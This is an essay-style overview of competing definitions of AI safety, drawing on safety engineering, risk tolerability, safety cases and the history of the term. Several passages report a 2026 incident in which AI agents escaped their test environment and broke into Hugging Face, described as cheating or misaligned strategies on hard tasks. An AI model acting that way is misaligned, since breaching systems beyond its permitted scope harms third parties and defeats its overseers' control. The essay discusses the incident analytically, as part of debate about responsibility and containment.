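# How AI safety should be defined: harm across the lifecycle, model behaviour, or future catastrophe

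## What a definition of AI safety has to settle

AI safety is the study and practice of preventing harm from artificial intelligence. The phrase refers to a field of research, a branch of public policy and a quality that developers say their products have. Nearly everyone who uses it agrees that it concerns harm, but they disagree about which harms count and where to look for them.

Suppose a bank's AI system rejects qualified loan applicants from one ethnic group more often than those from others. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, the journalist Albergotti (2024) quotes two people who would disagree about whether this is a failure of AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, says that preventing extinction and making banks' AI lend fairly are different projects and need different names. Alondra Nelson,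 who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, says that AI safety work always had a broad meaning and that some people now want to narrow it.

AI safety has four competing definitions. The engineering definition describes safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm in a stated context of use. The lifecycle definition describes AI safety as preventing or reducing harm of any kind or scale from developing, deploying and using AI. The model-centred definition describes it as getting a model to pursue the right objectives and behave acceptably, as measured on the model. The catastrophe definition limits the term to preventing very large or irreversible harm from advanced AI.

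The biased lender is a safety failure under the lifecycle definition but not under the catastrophe definition. Under the other two, the answer depends on further questions. An engineer would first ask whether safety covers harms like an unfair refusal. Someone with the model-centred view would ask whether the fault lies in the model or in the rules the bank built around it.

### Harm, risk and systems

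Harm is damage to people, property, society or the environment, but there is disagreement about how much non-physical damage it includes. Safety science, the discipline behind the safety standards for cars and industrial electronics, has concentrated on human health, property and the environment. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, list death, broken bones, burns and trauma as its core concerns. *Risk of What?* (2025) argues for adding non-physical harm where AI is involved, but cautions against adding systemic harm, which works through whole communities and institutions. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) already counts financial loss, privacy breaches and damaged reputations as harm.

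A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. If a self-driving car's camera misses pedestrians in the dark, the blind spot is the hazard and an injured pedestrian is the harm. The risk depends on facts outside the camera, such as how often the car drives at night, how fast it goes and whether a human is ready to brake. The same blind spot would carry almost no risk in a vehicle that only moves crates around a lit, empty warehouse.

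It matters whether "safe" describes a model or a system. A model is the trained network, apart from any product or setting. A system is the model plus the software, people, organisations and rules around it. *The difference between AI safety and responsible AI*, from a newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, emphasises the system. An aeroplane can be unsafe because of how it was built, even with a skilled and attentive pilot, but the article argues that it is more useful to ask which applications of AI are unsafe than to call the underlying technology unsafe. That seems right for a model that scores loan applications, but it is less convincing for a model that carries out long tasks on its own, because its training then determines much of what happens.

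Systems also have a lifecycle, which runs from choosing the problem and gathering data through training and deployment to use and retirement. Some harm occurs before anyone uses the product. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) mention environmental damage from training and harm to the workers who process the data. Early decisions can also cause harm later. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises much of the work on AI safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, because many of them start at the point of release. It argues that a developer in any other safety-critical industry could not test the finished product, ignore the decisions that led to it, and then declare it safe.

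Harm from AI can be accidental, or it can come from deliberate misuse. It can also be structural, meaning that it comes from changes in social, political or economic conditions, often with no single culprit. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, used these categories in 2023 and added "upstream" harm, such as poor labour practices in the supply chain. As Fearnley and Habli recount, it classed discriminatory hiring algorithms as accidents, along with car crashes. It counted misinformation as misuse when a person spreads it with AI, and as structural harm when a mass of it slowly erodes democratic institutions.

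A system can do damage while working exactly as its owner wants, because the owner's intent may itself be harmful. For that reason, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) rejects the assumption that a system is safe if it meets its intent.

### Safety and security

Many engineers distinguish safety from security by whether the harm was intended. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) apply that test to AI in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, where safety concerns unintended harm and security concerns resistance to deliberate attack.

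They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. To catch accidental corruption, Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes and compares. This doesn't work against Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because she can compute a new checksum for the altered text. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key shared only with Bob. The two problems look alike to Bob but need different tools. Similarly, a self-driving car may be safe in ordinary traffic and still be easy to hack, while a medical system may guard its data well and still give biased advice.

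Usage does not consistently follow this distinction. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review commissioned by about 30 governments, includes malicious use among its safety risks, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. The *Safety and Security Framework* goes further, using "safety" as the umbrella term for unacceptable outcomes, "whether accidental or adversarial".

Some cases also cannot be classified by intent. In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in "primarily as a security issue" and later attributed it to models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Researchers were similarly divided, according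 to RTTNews' *AI Safety Debate Intensifies After OpenAI Model Breached Hugging Face Systems* (2026). Some wanted stronger containment and monitoring, and others wanted models trained not to pursue unintended goals.

Others object to calling such agents rogue. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity quoted in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026), denies that anything had "gone rogue", saying the agent cheated to finish its task. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) focuses instead on the environment OpenAI designed and the decisions its managers made.

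Judged by intent, the same event was an attack on Hugging Face and an accident for OpenAI. Classifying it as one or the other would require deciding whether software pursuing a goal can intend anything. The adversaries Lin and colleagues have in mind are hackers, criminals, states and insiders, so their definitions don't settle this question.

### Safe systems and safety research

The question "What is AI safety?" can mean either "When is an AI system safe?" or "Which research counts as AI safety?" Lin and colleagues answer the first by defining safety as a property of an AI system. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the second by proposing that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems.

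Whether a system is safe is a separate question from which research counts as AI safety research. A self-driving car with worn brakes is unsafe, yet nobody thinks that brake research is AI safety research. A study of how a language model stores facts may belong to the field without showing that any system is safe. Someone could consistently hold that the biased loan system is unsafe and that the study of biased lending belongs to AI ethics, the research community concerned with fairness, accountability, transparency and social harm. Yudkowsky's remark is about the names of projects, so it leaves open whether he would call the bank's system safe.

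Confusing the questions also causes trouble within the field. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* objects to the title "AI safety researcher" because it treats making an AGI safe as the whole problem. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to do most intellectual work that humans can.) The paper says this leads some people to imagine success as a machine that is safe but useless.

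### What a definition can be for

A definition may report how people use a term, in which case it can be checked against what they say and write. Fearnley and Habli take this approach, using the idea of "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to broaden over time. "Bullying" once meant intentional, repeated aggression among children against somebody weaker, and later came to include unrepeated acts, adults at work and exclusion. On their evidence, "safety" in AI has broadened to include new kinds of harm, namely systemic injustice and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects), as well as milder harm to emotional wellbeing. They decline to say whether this broadening is progress.

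A definition may instead fix a term's meaning for one document. Such a definition can hardly be wrong, but it can determine the results in advance. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how AI research deals with race, used a language model to sort papers into classes. Its definition of AI safety covered research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. It classed work on social bias in language models as "ethics" unless a paper treated bias mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced systems. The finding that race research counts as ethics therefore followed partly from the definitions, as the paper acknowledges. To address this, the study added measures that do not depend on the label, including how often safety papers engage with race and where race-focused work appears.

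The remaining task is to improve a concept, which philosophers call conceptual engineering. This means stating what the concept is for and then asking which version would serve that purpose best. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want a concept of AI safety that explains why the field's central research programmes belong together and that helps to reduce the harm AI systems cause. They favour a version of the lifecycle definition. Their proposal is about how researchers ought to use the term, so the fact that many use it more narrowly does not rebut it. A critic has to show that another definition serves their two purposes better, or that those purposes are the wrong ones.

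Even a definition that only describes how people use "AI safety" has to choose between the concept they think they are following and the one that governs how they sort cases, because the two can differ. Philosophers call these the manifest concept and the operative concept. A conference might invite papers on "preventing harm from AI" while its reviewers routinely send papers on biased lending elsewhere. Its operative concept would then be narrower than its manifest one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that much of the field is in this position. We can check by looking at what people publish, fund and regulate, rather than at their opening definitions.

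### A short history of the term

The worry about advanced AI is older than the name "AI safety". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the early ideas from the computing pioneer Alan Turing to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued that a machine better than humans at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The writer Vernor Vinge took up the idea in 1993 and raised the possibility of human extinction. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Burden et al. call all this "AI existential safety", a later label. Yudkowsky's own term was "Friendly AI".

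By about 2014 the term "Friendly AI" embarrassed some of his colleagues. Luke Muehlhauser, of the same institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, weighed the alternatives in *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"*. "Friendly AI" sounded whimsical for a serious research programme, whereas people like being safe and governments like to say they fund safety. Muehlhauser settled on "AGI safety", or "AI safety" for audiences who did not know what AGI meant. One commenter objected that enthusiasts for technology hear "safety" as a demand for unlimited spending on tiny risks.

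David Krueger was a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute and is a long-time member of the community worried about extinction. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he writes that the community adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to gain legitimacy, by widening the subject to include problems like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. The widening worked well enough that some members wanted a narrower term again. They took up "alignment", which means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend, and later "existential safety".

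This is one insider's view, and some parts of it are better supported than others. The date is approximate, since Muehlhauser describes researchers who were already using "AI safety" without fuss. The widening is well documented. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that set much of the field's early technical agenda, was about accidents caused by poor design in real-world systems. The motive is harder to establish. In Muehlhauser's post, insiders do choose a name for its effect on outsiders, but Muehlhauser wanted to make work on AGI respectable, not to widen the subject. Lin and colleagues and Fearnley and Habli give a more ordinary explanation, that the meaning broadened as the technology spread. Both explanations could be true.

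The move to "alignment" has better support. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?*, a LessWrong forum post, favours the word because "AI safety" had come to cover general ethical and security concerns. Its author had heard this preference only from people in one social circle.

Nelson holds that "AI safety" had a broad meaning from the start, whereas Krueger holds that it first referred to extinction and later came to include car crashes. Albergotti reports that for most of the decade before 2024 only a small group of people who worried about catastrophe used the phrase, and that people who studied bias or surveillance saw themselves as working in separate fields. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) likewise traces the field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Nelson can point to academics and company "trust and safety" teams who were working on safe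 algorithms, but there is weaker evidence that they called this work AI safety. Fearnley and Habli, who begin from safety science, think extinction was added to a meaning that already covered car crashes.

Governments have recently begun to replace the label "safety" with "security". In February 2025, Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) described moves by the US and British governments to treat AI safety mainly as a security matter, and noted that a narrower approach might leave out bias. Britain's institute now has "Security" in its name. Krueger attributes the rebranding to politics, after the Trump administration and technology interests had tied "safety" to "wokeness". The older word is still used, however. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about superintelligence, Texas Public Radio's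 *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) described the argument that followed as a debate about AI safety.

### What depends on the boundary

Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that a definition doesn't harm anyone directly, but argue that it can do so indirectly, because the boundary of a field affects what its members read, which projects get priority and whom politicians consult as experts. If studies of biased lending fall outside AI safety, AI safety funders will tend to pass them over, and politicians holding hearings on AI safety will tend not to call the people who wrote them. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it.

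A broad definition also has drawbacks. Albergotti compares it to asking the US workplace safety agency to also handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. No single agency or profession has the capacity for all of that, and people trying to prevent a catastrophe would be drawn into political disputes about chatbots.

The label also affects which remedy people choose. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, agree that AI makes biological threats worse, but they object to recasting the threat as an "AI safety" problem and looking to alignment for the solution. In their view, AI amplifies an existing weakness, much of which is a failure to fund pandemic preparedness. A 2019 report estimated that preparedness would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar complaint about the official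 inquiries into the Hugging Face break-in. They warn that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour may end up building the company's defence.

Lawmakers have to define safety, because a law that requires AI to be safe needs a test for it. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* compares the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a California bill on advanced models, and finds that they define safety differently. A model that counts as safe under the bill might still fail the Blueprint's standard.

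## The engineering definition: freedom from unacceptable risk

Safety engineers defined safety long before anyone spoke of "AI safety", and some think their definition works for AI too. Ibrahim Habli's *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2024) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI".

Habli takes "use" to mean an algorithm at work in its setting. The setting includes other software and hardware, the physical surroundings, the people involved and wider conditions, such as a hospital's reliance on technology to make up for a shortage of staff. A trained model that nobody runs is therefore neither safe nor unsafe in this sense.

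AI may cause harm directly, as when it steers a car into someone, or indirectly, as when a doctor follows its bad advice. The causes can go back to how developers gathered the data. But the harm has to come from the system's use, so the definition, read literally, leaves out injuries to the workers who label the data.

Habli defines harm more broadly than the older standards do, including discrimination and misinformation, but wants engineers to keep their specialised methods for physical and psychological harm. Intent also matters, though some harms are neither accidents nor attacks. A surgeon's incision, for example, is deliberate harm that the expected benefit may justify.

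The definition refers to risk because people can rarely avoid harm altogether. Whether a risk is unacceptable depends on who bears it and what else is at stake, which Habli calls a social rather than a technical question. The people affected, or regulators acting for them, should take part in the decision, which weakens the complaint that an engineering definition has no room for philosophy or policy. No one can be certain that a system is free from unacceptable risk, and engineers' confidence depends on their assumptions and on how well the protective measures work.

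### Where the definition comes from

Only the last six words of Habli's definition are new. The rest appears in *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, which took the wording from a 1986 guide. IEC (2022) uses a shorter version, "freedom from unacceptable risk", to explain IEC 61508, its general standard for electronic and programmable safety equipment.

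The current edition of the guide, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" and treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society", so a safe product can still hurt someone. ISO/IEC warns that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, and it advises against using the word as a label where it adds no information. For example, it recommends that standards use "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". By the same advice, a company should say what its chatbot does, such as refusing requests for bomb-making instructions, instead of calling it safe.

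ISO/IEC also ranks the ways of reducing risk. Designers should first try to remove the hazard by changing the design. If they can't, they should add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for users. Design changes come first because guards fail and people ignore instructions. A notice telling chatbot users that answers may be wrong is therefore among the weakest protections.

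### Calculating a risk and judging it

Suppose an AI-controlled robot works in a factory alongside one maintenance technician. One hazard is that the robot may move while the technician is inside its enclosure, which could be fatal. The other is that it may drop small parts on the technician's feet.

To estimate how likely a harm is, ISO/IEC considers how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often the hazardous event occurs and whether they can avoid the harm. If the technician spends 200 hours a year inside the enclosure and the robot moves unexpectedly once every 10,000 hours, there are on average 0.02 unexpected movements a year with the technician inside. If the technician fails to get clear one time in ten, and every such failure is fatal, the risk of death is 0.002 a year, or 1 in 500. Dropped parts also bruise a foot five times a year.

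Comparing the two requires a scale of severity, and the right scale cannot be determined by measuring the robot. If a bruise counts as 1 and a death as 1,000, the unexpected movement scores 0.002 × 1,000 = 2 and the dropped parts score 5 × 1 = 5, so the dropped parts are the greater risk. If a death counts as 10,000, the movement scores 20 and becomes the greater risk.

One way around this is to limit only the risk of death. King's College London's *Concepts of Risk* reports that Britain's 1985 radiation rules were based on an acceptable limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers. Regulators expected that about 1 in 1,600 workers who received a radiation dose of 50 millisieverts in a year would eventually die from it. This was below the limit, so they made 50 millisieverts the maximum yearly dose.

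The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has developed a more general framework. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues describe its three regions in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. Some risks are unacceptable, some are broadly acceptable, and those in between are tolerable only if they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under that test, a company may stop reducing a risk when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

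At 1 in 500, the robot's risk of killing the technician is unacceptable because it exceeds the limit of 1 in 1,000. If the factory fits a lock that cuts the power before anyone can enter, and the lock fails one time in 100, the risk falls to 1 in 50,000. (Engineers call the lock's failure rate its "probability of failure on demand" and use such figures to define safety integrity levels, which are targets for how dependable a protective function must be.) The robot now meets the limit, but ALARP still requires a second lock if it would cost little and reduce the risk much further.

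In 1990, ISO/IEC distinguished evaluating a risk, "an empirical scientific activity", from judging safety, which meant deciding whether that risk was acceptable to society. The two tasks overlap in the robot example, because somebody has to decide how to weigh deaths against bruises before the risk can be expressed as a single figure. Habli goes further and calls risk itself "a social construct", shaped by uncertainties such as how people will actually use a tool. That seems too strong. How often the robot moves unexpectedly doesn't depend on what society thinks, although any estimate of it involves choices about what to count and which data to trust.

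A limit may also change because the data behind it have been reappraised, even if people are as willing to accept risk as before. Hansard (2002), the record of the British Parliament, shows that from 2000 the yearly radiation limit fell from 50 to 20 millisieverts for workers and from 5 to 1 for the public. King's College London mentions a reappraisal of the underlying data.

The HSE's work on tolerable risk began with a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The HSE recounts that the inquiry's chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". The most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier AI, have had nothing similar. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that they lack the established regulations and standards that engineers in other industries use to derive safety requirements.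 A developer who declares such a model acceptably safe therefore also chooses what counts as acceptable.

### Accidents in which every part works

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that accidents often begin without a broken part, so engineers can't make a system safe just by making each part dependable. (AUC is a common score for how well a model sorts cases.) The paper calls safety "emergent", meaning that it depends on how the parts interact and is much easier to describe for the whole system than for any part. The parts include people and organisations as well as software.

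They illustrate this with the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. On their account, Soviet leaders wanted new nuclear power stations quickly, and in the rush the industry ignored hazards and design flaws. Engineers made apparently insignificant changes to control rod components and kept inadequate records of the changes. Before the accident, a planned safety test was delayed by many hours, into the night, because nearby factories needed electricity to meet their end-of-quarter quotas. The delay created a hazardous condition that the late shift did not recognise. The operators insisted afterwards they had followed procedure, and Kroll and colleagues report that the investigation found no specific component failure and no departure from procedure.

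The claim about procedure is the most contestable, since other explanations of Chernobyl put much of the blame on the operators. A badly designed part may still match its specification, in which case testing it against the specification will not reveal the flaw. This answers another possible objection, that a reactor with design flaws did have faulty parts.

Something similar happened with an American healthcare model that helped decide which patients should get extra care. It used the cost of a patient's care to estimate how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model would have underestimated their needs no matter how accurately it predicted costs. The developers had been concerned about bias but had not seen that their choice of measure would produce it.

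Putting a human in charge does not always help either. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed a person with a bicycle after failing to recognise them. The safety driver was charged with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues argue that people make poor backups for automation because they lose track of what is happening when they are not in control. In this case a component did fail, but the company had also relied on a safeguard with a well-known weakness.

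Kroll and colleagues don't fully accept the inherited engineering definition. They distinguish safety, which aims to eliminate a defined set of losses, from risk management, which trades losses against other things. In their view, ALARP belongs to risk management and can make a danger look acceptable merely because someone has put a price on reducing it. The two positions are closer in practice than they sound, since ISO/IEC also prefers to design hazards out, and Kroll and colleagues concede that nobody can prove a system absolutely safe. They would still be less satisfied than ISO/IEC with the factory's lock, because a robot that never needed anyone inside its enclosure would remove the hazard.

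### Why meeting the intent is not enough

Engineers also distinguish between what a system is meant to achieve and what it must not do in the process. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf gives the example of a self-driving car approaching a turn. A system requirement is that the car should get into the correct lane, but a car could do this every time and still cause crashes. A safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user travelling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared.

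Khlaaf uses this distinction to argue that showing a system is aligned does not show that it is safe. A system requirement expresses what the people behind a system want from it. Khlaaf counts the human values that alignment aims at among these wants, and so treats alignment as a kind of system requirement. Safety requirements come from studying the harm a system might do even when it meets its system requirements.

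An alignment researcher might reply that human values include not running into other drivers, so a fully aligned car would meet both requirements. Khlaaf is clearly right if "intent" means the goals that developers have written down, but if it means everything people would want on reflection, most unsafe behaviour would also count as misaligned. Khlaaf anticipates part of this reply by pointing out that a complex system will have hazards its developers have not thought of, even when they specify values meant to prevent harm, and somebody still has to look for them. That is a good reason to require a hazard analysis under either meaning of alignment.

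McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that engineers traditionally looked for failures and assumed that a system working as intended was safe. That assumption no longer held for self-driving cars, and a recent automotive standard covers the "safety of the intended function".

Roel Dobbe (2025) makes a related complaint in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the *International AI Safety Report*. The report concluded that no current method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. Dobbe argues that this finding is about the reliability of models, which is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety.

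To show that reliability is not sufficient for safety, Dobbe cites facial recognition, which can work perfectly and help someone with malicious intent to marginalise a group. Engineers who sort harm by intent would call this a security problem, so the healthcare model is a better example, since nobody meant any harm. To show that reliability is not necessary, Dobbe cites AI weather forecasts in aviation. The forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flights remain safe because live measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather. This example is more persuasive, but it depends on something outside the model catching its mistakes in time. Safety depends more on the model being right when a system's operators are less able to check or undo what it does.

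### Systems with no single use

The analysis so far assumes that engineers know what a system is for. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can write code, give medical advice or control other software. Habli observes that developers often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose for such models. The businesses that build on these models know the purpose, but they often lack access to the model and its training data, so they cannot accurately estimate how likely harm is.

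Khlaaf would deal with this by assessing one use at a time. Makers of self-driving cars already specify an "operational design domain", the conditions in which a car can drive properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Khlaaf extends the idea to other AI, with categories for the application, the people involved, the groups at risk and the ways the system could cause harm. Similarly, aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general.

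Dobbe is more pessimistic and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, arguing that nobody can judge safety without a context, so a model meant to work in every context cannot be safe in itself. Making systems more general also makes them more complex and harder to understand, and Dobbe prefers simpler models for many safety-critical jobs. The argument about context establishes less than the word "oxymoron" suggests. It shows that "this model is safe" is an incomplete statement, like "this chemical is safe", but the model may still be acceptably safe in each context where people use it.

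McDermid and colleagues call the assessment of a system in its context "downstream" safety, and AI developers' work on a model's general capabilities "upstream" safety. A humanoid robot needs different protections in a care home than in a factory. In the care home it will touch frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can use. In the factory the people at risk are mainly maintenance staff, who need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

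Upstream safety, by contrast, concerns risks such as a model evading human control or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers investigate these risks by testing the model and by red teaming, in which experts try to make it misbehave. A target in ordinary safety engineering might be at most one dangerous failure per million hours. McDermid and colleagues compare this with tests in which tens of per cent of attempts to get around a model's safeguards succeeded. They add that the importance of this apparently enormous gap depends on the context. The two figures also measure different things, since the first counts failures in operation and the second counts successful attempts to cause a failure.

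Assessing a general model once and reusing the result everywhere would probably be difficult. Car makers have tried this with components such as a flat electric motor, which might drive one wheel or a whole axle. McDermid and colleagues found it harder to analyse every possible arrangement of the motor than to analyse an actual car, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

McDermid and colleagues therefore want to connect the two kinds of work. Upstream researchers know, for instance, that models often do badly on data unlike their training data. Downstream engineers could turn this into specific questions, such as whether a car that learned French road signs would misread German ones. Tests of the general model would then be one part of a larger argument that also covers the application and the system around it. McDermid and colleagues also warn that an AI used to guard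 another may make the same mistake at the same moment if both learned from the same data.

Some dangers are not tied to any one application. Someone who steals a model can use it in ways its developer never assessed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also left the setting in which OpenAI was testing them. The engineering definition can cover such cases, because Khlaaf's method includes asking how a system might escape its intended conditions. But an escaped system's context could be almost anything connected to the internet, which removes much of the advantage of working from a known context.

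### When a safety case should begin

Engineers in many industries write a safety case to show that a system is acceptably safe. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. AI companies have adopted the idea, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies. In 2026 a dispute arose over whether AI researchers had taken the name but left out much of the method.

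*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, co-authored by Habli, contends that they had. It mainly criticises papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, which justify safety cases for AI partly on the grounds that aviation and nuclear power use them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* replies that this justification works only if AI developers also use safety cases the way those industries do. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing how it copes with bird strikes is one step among many. Clymer and colleagues, in contrast, say they focus on deployment decisions.

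The two positions are closer than this suggests. Clymer and colleagues say their framework could also apply to decisions about whether to continue training, and Hilton and colleagues later discussed a separate safety case for the first stage of training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects to this separate case too, because splitting the argument into stages makes it easy to miss how decisions at one stage affect another.

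Tests of the finished product may also deserve more weight in AI than in aerospace because, as Khlaaf points out, a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. An engineer can infer much about an engine from its drawings, but a developer may discover what a model can do only after training it. Evidence from development is therefore weaker for AI than the comparison with engines implies.

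That does not justify starting a safety case at release. Developers still choose the data, training methods and safeguards, and they run models inside the company before customers see them. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so a safety case about release to customers would not have covered it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* makes the better argument about when to begin.

### Risks with no record of failure

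A common objection to the engineering definition is that nobody can calculate the risk of something that has never happened. The factory could count how often its robot moved unexpectedly, but there are no such records for an AI system escaping human control. Even records of more familiar failures may be out of date as soon as a new model appears.

Engineers have faced a milder form of this problem. Mechanical parts wear out at random, at rates their makers can measure, but software fails because of mistakes in its design. Khlaaf argues that treating software failures as random hides their causes. Software engineers responded by requiring more rigorous methods where a failure would be more serious. Khlaaf admits that this approach only partly carries over to AI, because many of those methods, such as mathematical proof that a program behaves correctly, do not yet work for trained models.

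Another response is to do without exact figures. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* applies the categories of unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable to risks "whether or not they are quantifiable". Khlaaf sorts hazards into broad bands of severity and likelihood. For example, Khlaaf rates the hazard of a language model giving answers that favour some groups and harm others as "critical" in severity and "occasional" in likelihood, which means between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The bands help a developer decide which hazard to deal with first, but assigning a hazard to a band still requires some evidence, and Khlaaf leaves how to estimate likelihood to future research.

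Kroll and colleagues favour STAMP, a method that avoids probabilities. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed it, argues that the probability of an accident in a complex system is unknowable. Analysts start with the losses that people want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback those controllers receive, and use it to look for ways the system could reach a dangerous state. For the factory robot, they might find that the technician can enter without the control software receiving any signal. They can fix this without knowing how often it would have killed someone. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether STAMP works as well for AI. Passing such an analysis could also give people false confidence.

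These replies show that engineers can find and reduce risks they cannot measure, but not that anyone can tell when the remaining risk is acceptable, which the definition requires. This is hardest for the worst outcomes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that if a system has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity appears to be infinite. Multiplying that severity by any likelihood above zero gives an infinite risk, so no such system could ever be acceptable. The paper's answer is ALARP. But if the harm is infinite, no precaution that reduces its likelihood can be grossly disproportionate, however much it costs. ALARP helps only once somebody has given the catastrophe a finite weight, and engineering offers no way to choose that weight. Khlaaf's bands avoid the infinity by placing a single death in the top category, "catastrophic", with no higher category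 for the end of humanity.

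## The lifecycle definition: preventing harm in development, deployment and use

Unlike the engineering definition, the lifecycle definition doesn't require anyone to decide how much risk is acceptable, because its best-known version defines AI safety by the aim of the research. That version, Harding and Kirk-Giannini's "Safety Conception", counts a research project as AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment".

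The definition depends on a project's aims, so a project can count as AI safety even if it fails to prevent harm. The definition also doesn't distinguish between kinds or sizes of harm, so a study of biased lending counts as AI safety just as much as a study of how AI might help terrorists.

### What each wording includes

In their abstract, Harding and Kirk-Giannini say more loosely that AI safety aims to reduce "the harms caused by AI systems". D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe the field in nearly the same way. Neither wording mentions a stage of the lifecycle, and this matters for people harmed before a working system exists. Suppose a contractor pays people very little to sort violent images so that a model can learn to recognise such images, and the work distresses them. The model can't have caused their distress, because it doesn't exist yet.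 The fuller wording covers these workers because sorting the images is part of development.

Habli refers only to the use of AI, which leaves these workers out. Adding "use" to the Safety Conception would change little, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini evidently count what users do as part of deployment. They treat content filters and watermarks (hidden marks that identify AI-generated material) as measures for that stage. Naming use separately still helps to remind readers that the company that releases a model and the hospital that relies on it have different responsibilities. Naming development matters more, because a definition that mentioned only deployment could miss the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test.

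A definition can also name more stages of the lifecycle but cover fewer harms. *ASTRA*, a risk framework for India (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), includes "development, deployment, and usage" but counts only hazards that come from flaws in a system's design. Its rule of thumb is to ask whether a new version of the AI could reduce the risk. A new version might stop a lending model from discriminating by caste, but it wouldn't improve the pay of the people who labelled its data.

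### From the choice of problem to retirement

Harm can begin with the choice of what to build. Aggarwal and colleagues give the example of a farming tool that benefits large farms but leaves out smallholders with poor internet connections. Developers could discover this by talking to smallholders before designing the tool.

The next stage is gathering data. *Seizing the 'AI moment'* (Davies and Birtwistle, 2023) reports that poor labour practices in the AI supply chain mostly affect low-income workers in the Global South. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *An end to end view of AI safety*, companies that buy AI often lack the information they need to assess risks, partly because the human labour behind supposedly automated systems is invisible. Buyers could require suppliers to disclose who prepared the data and on what terms.

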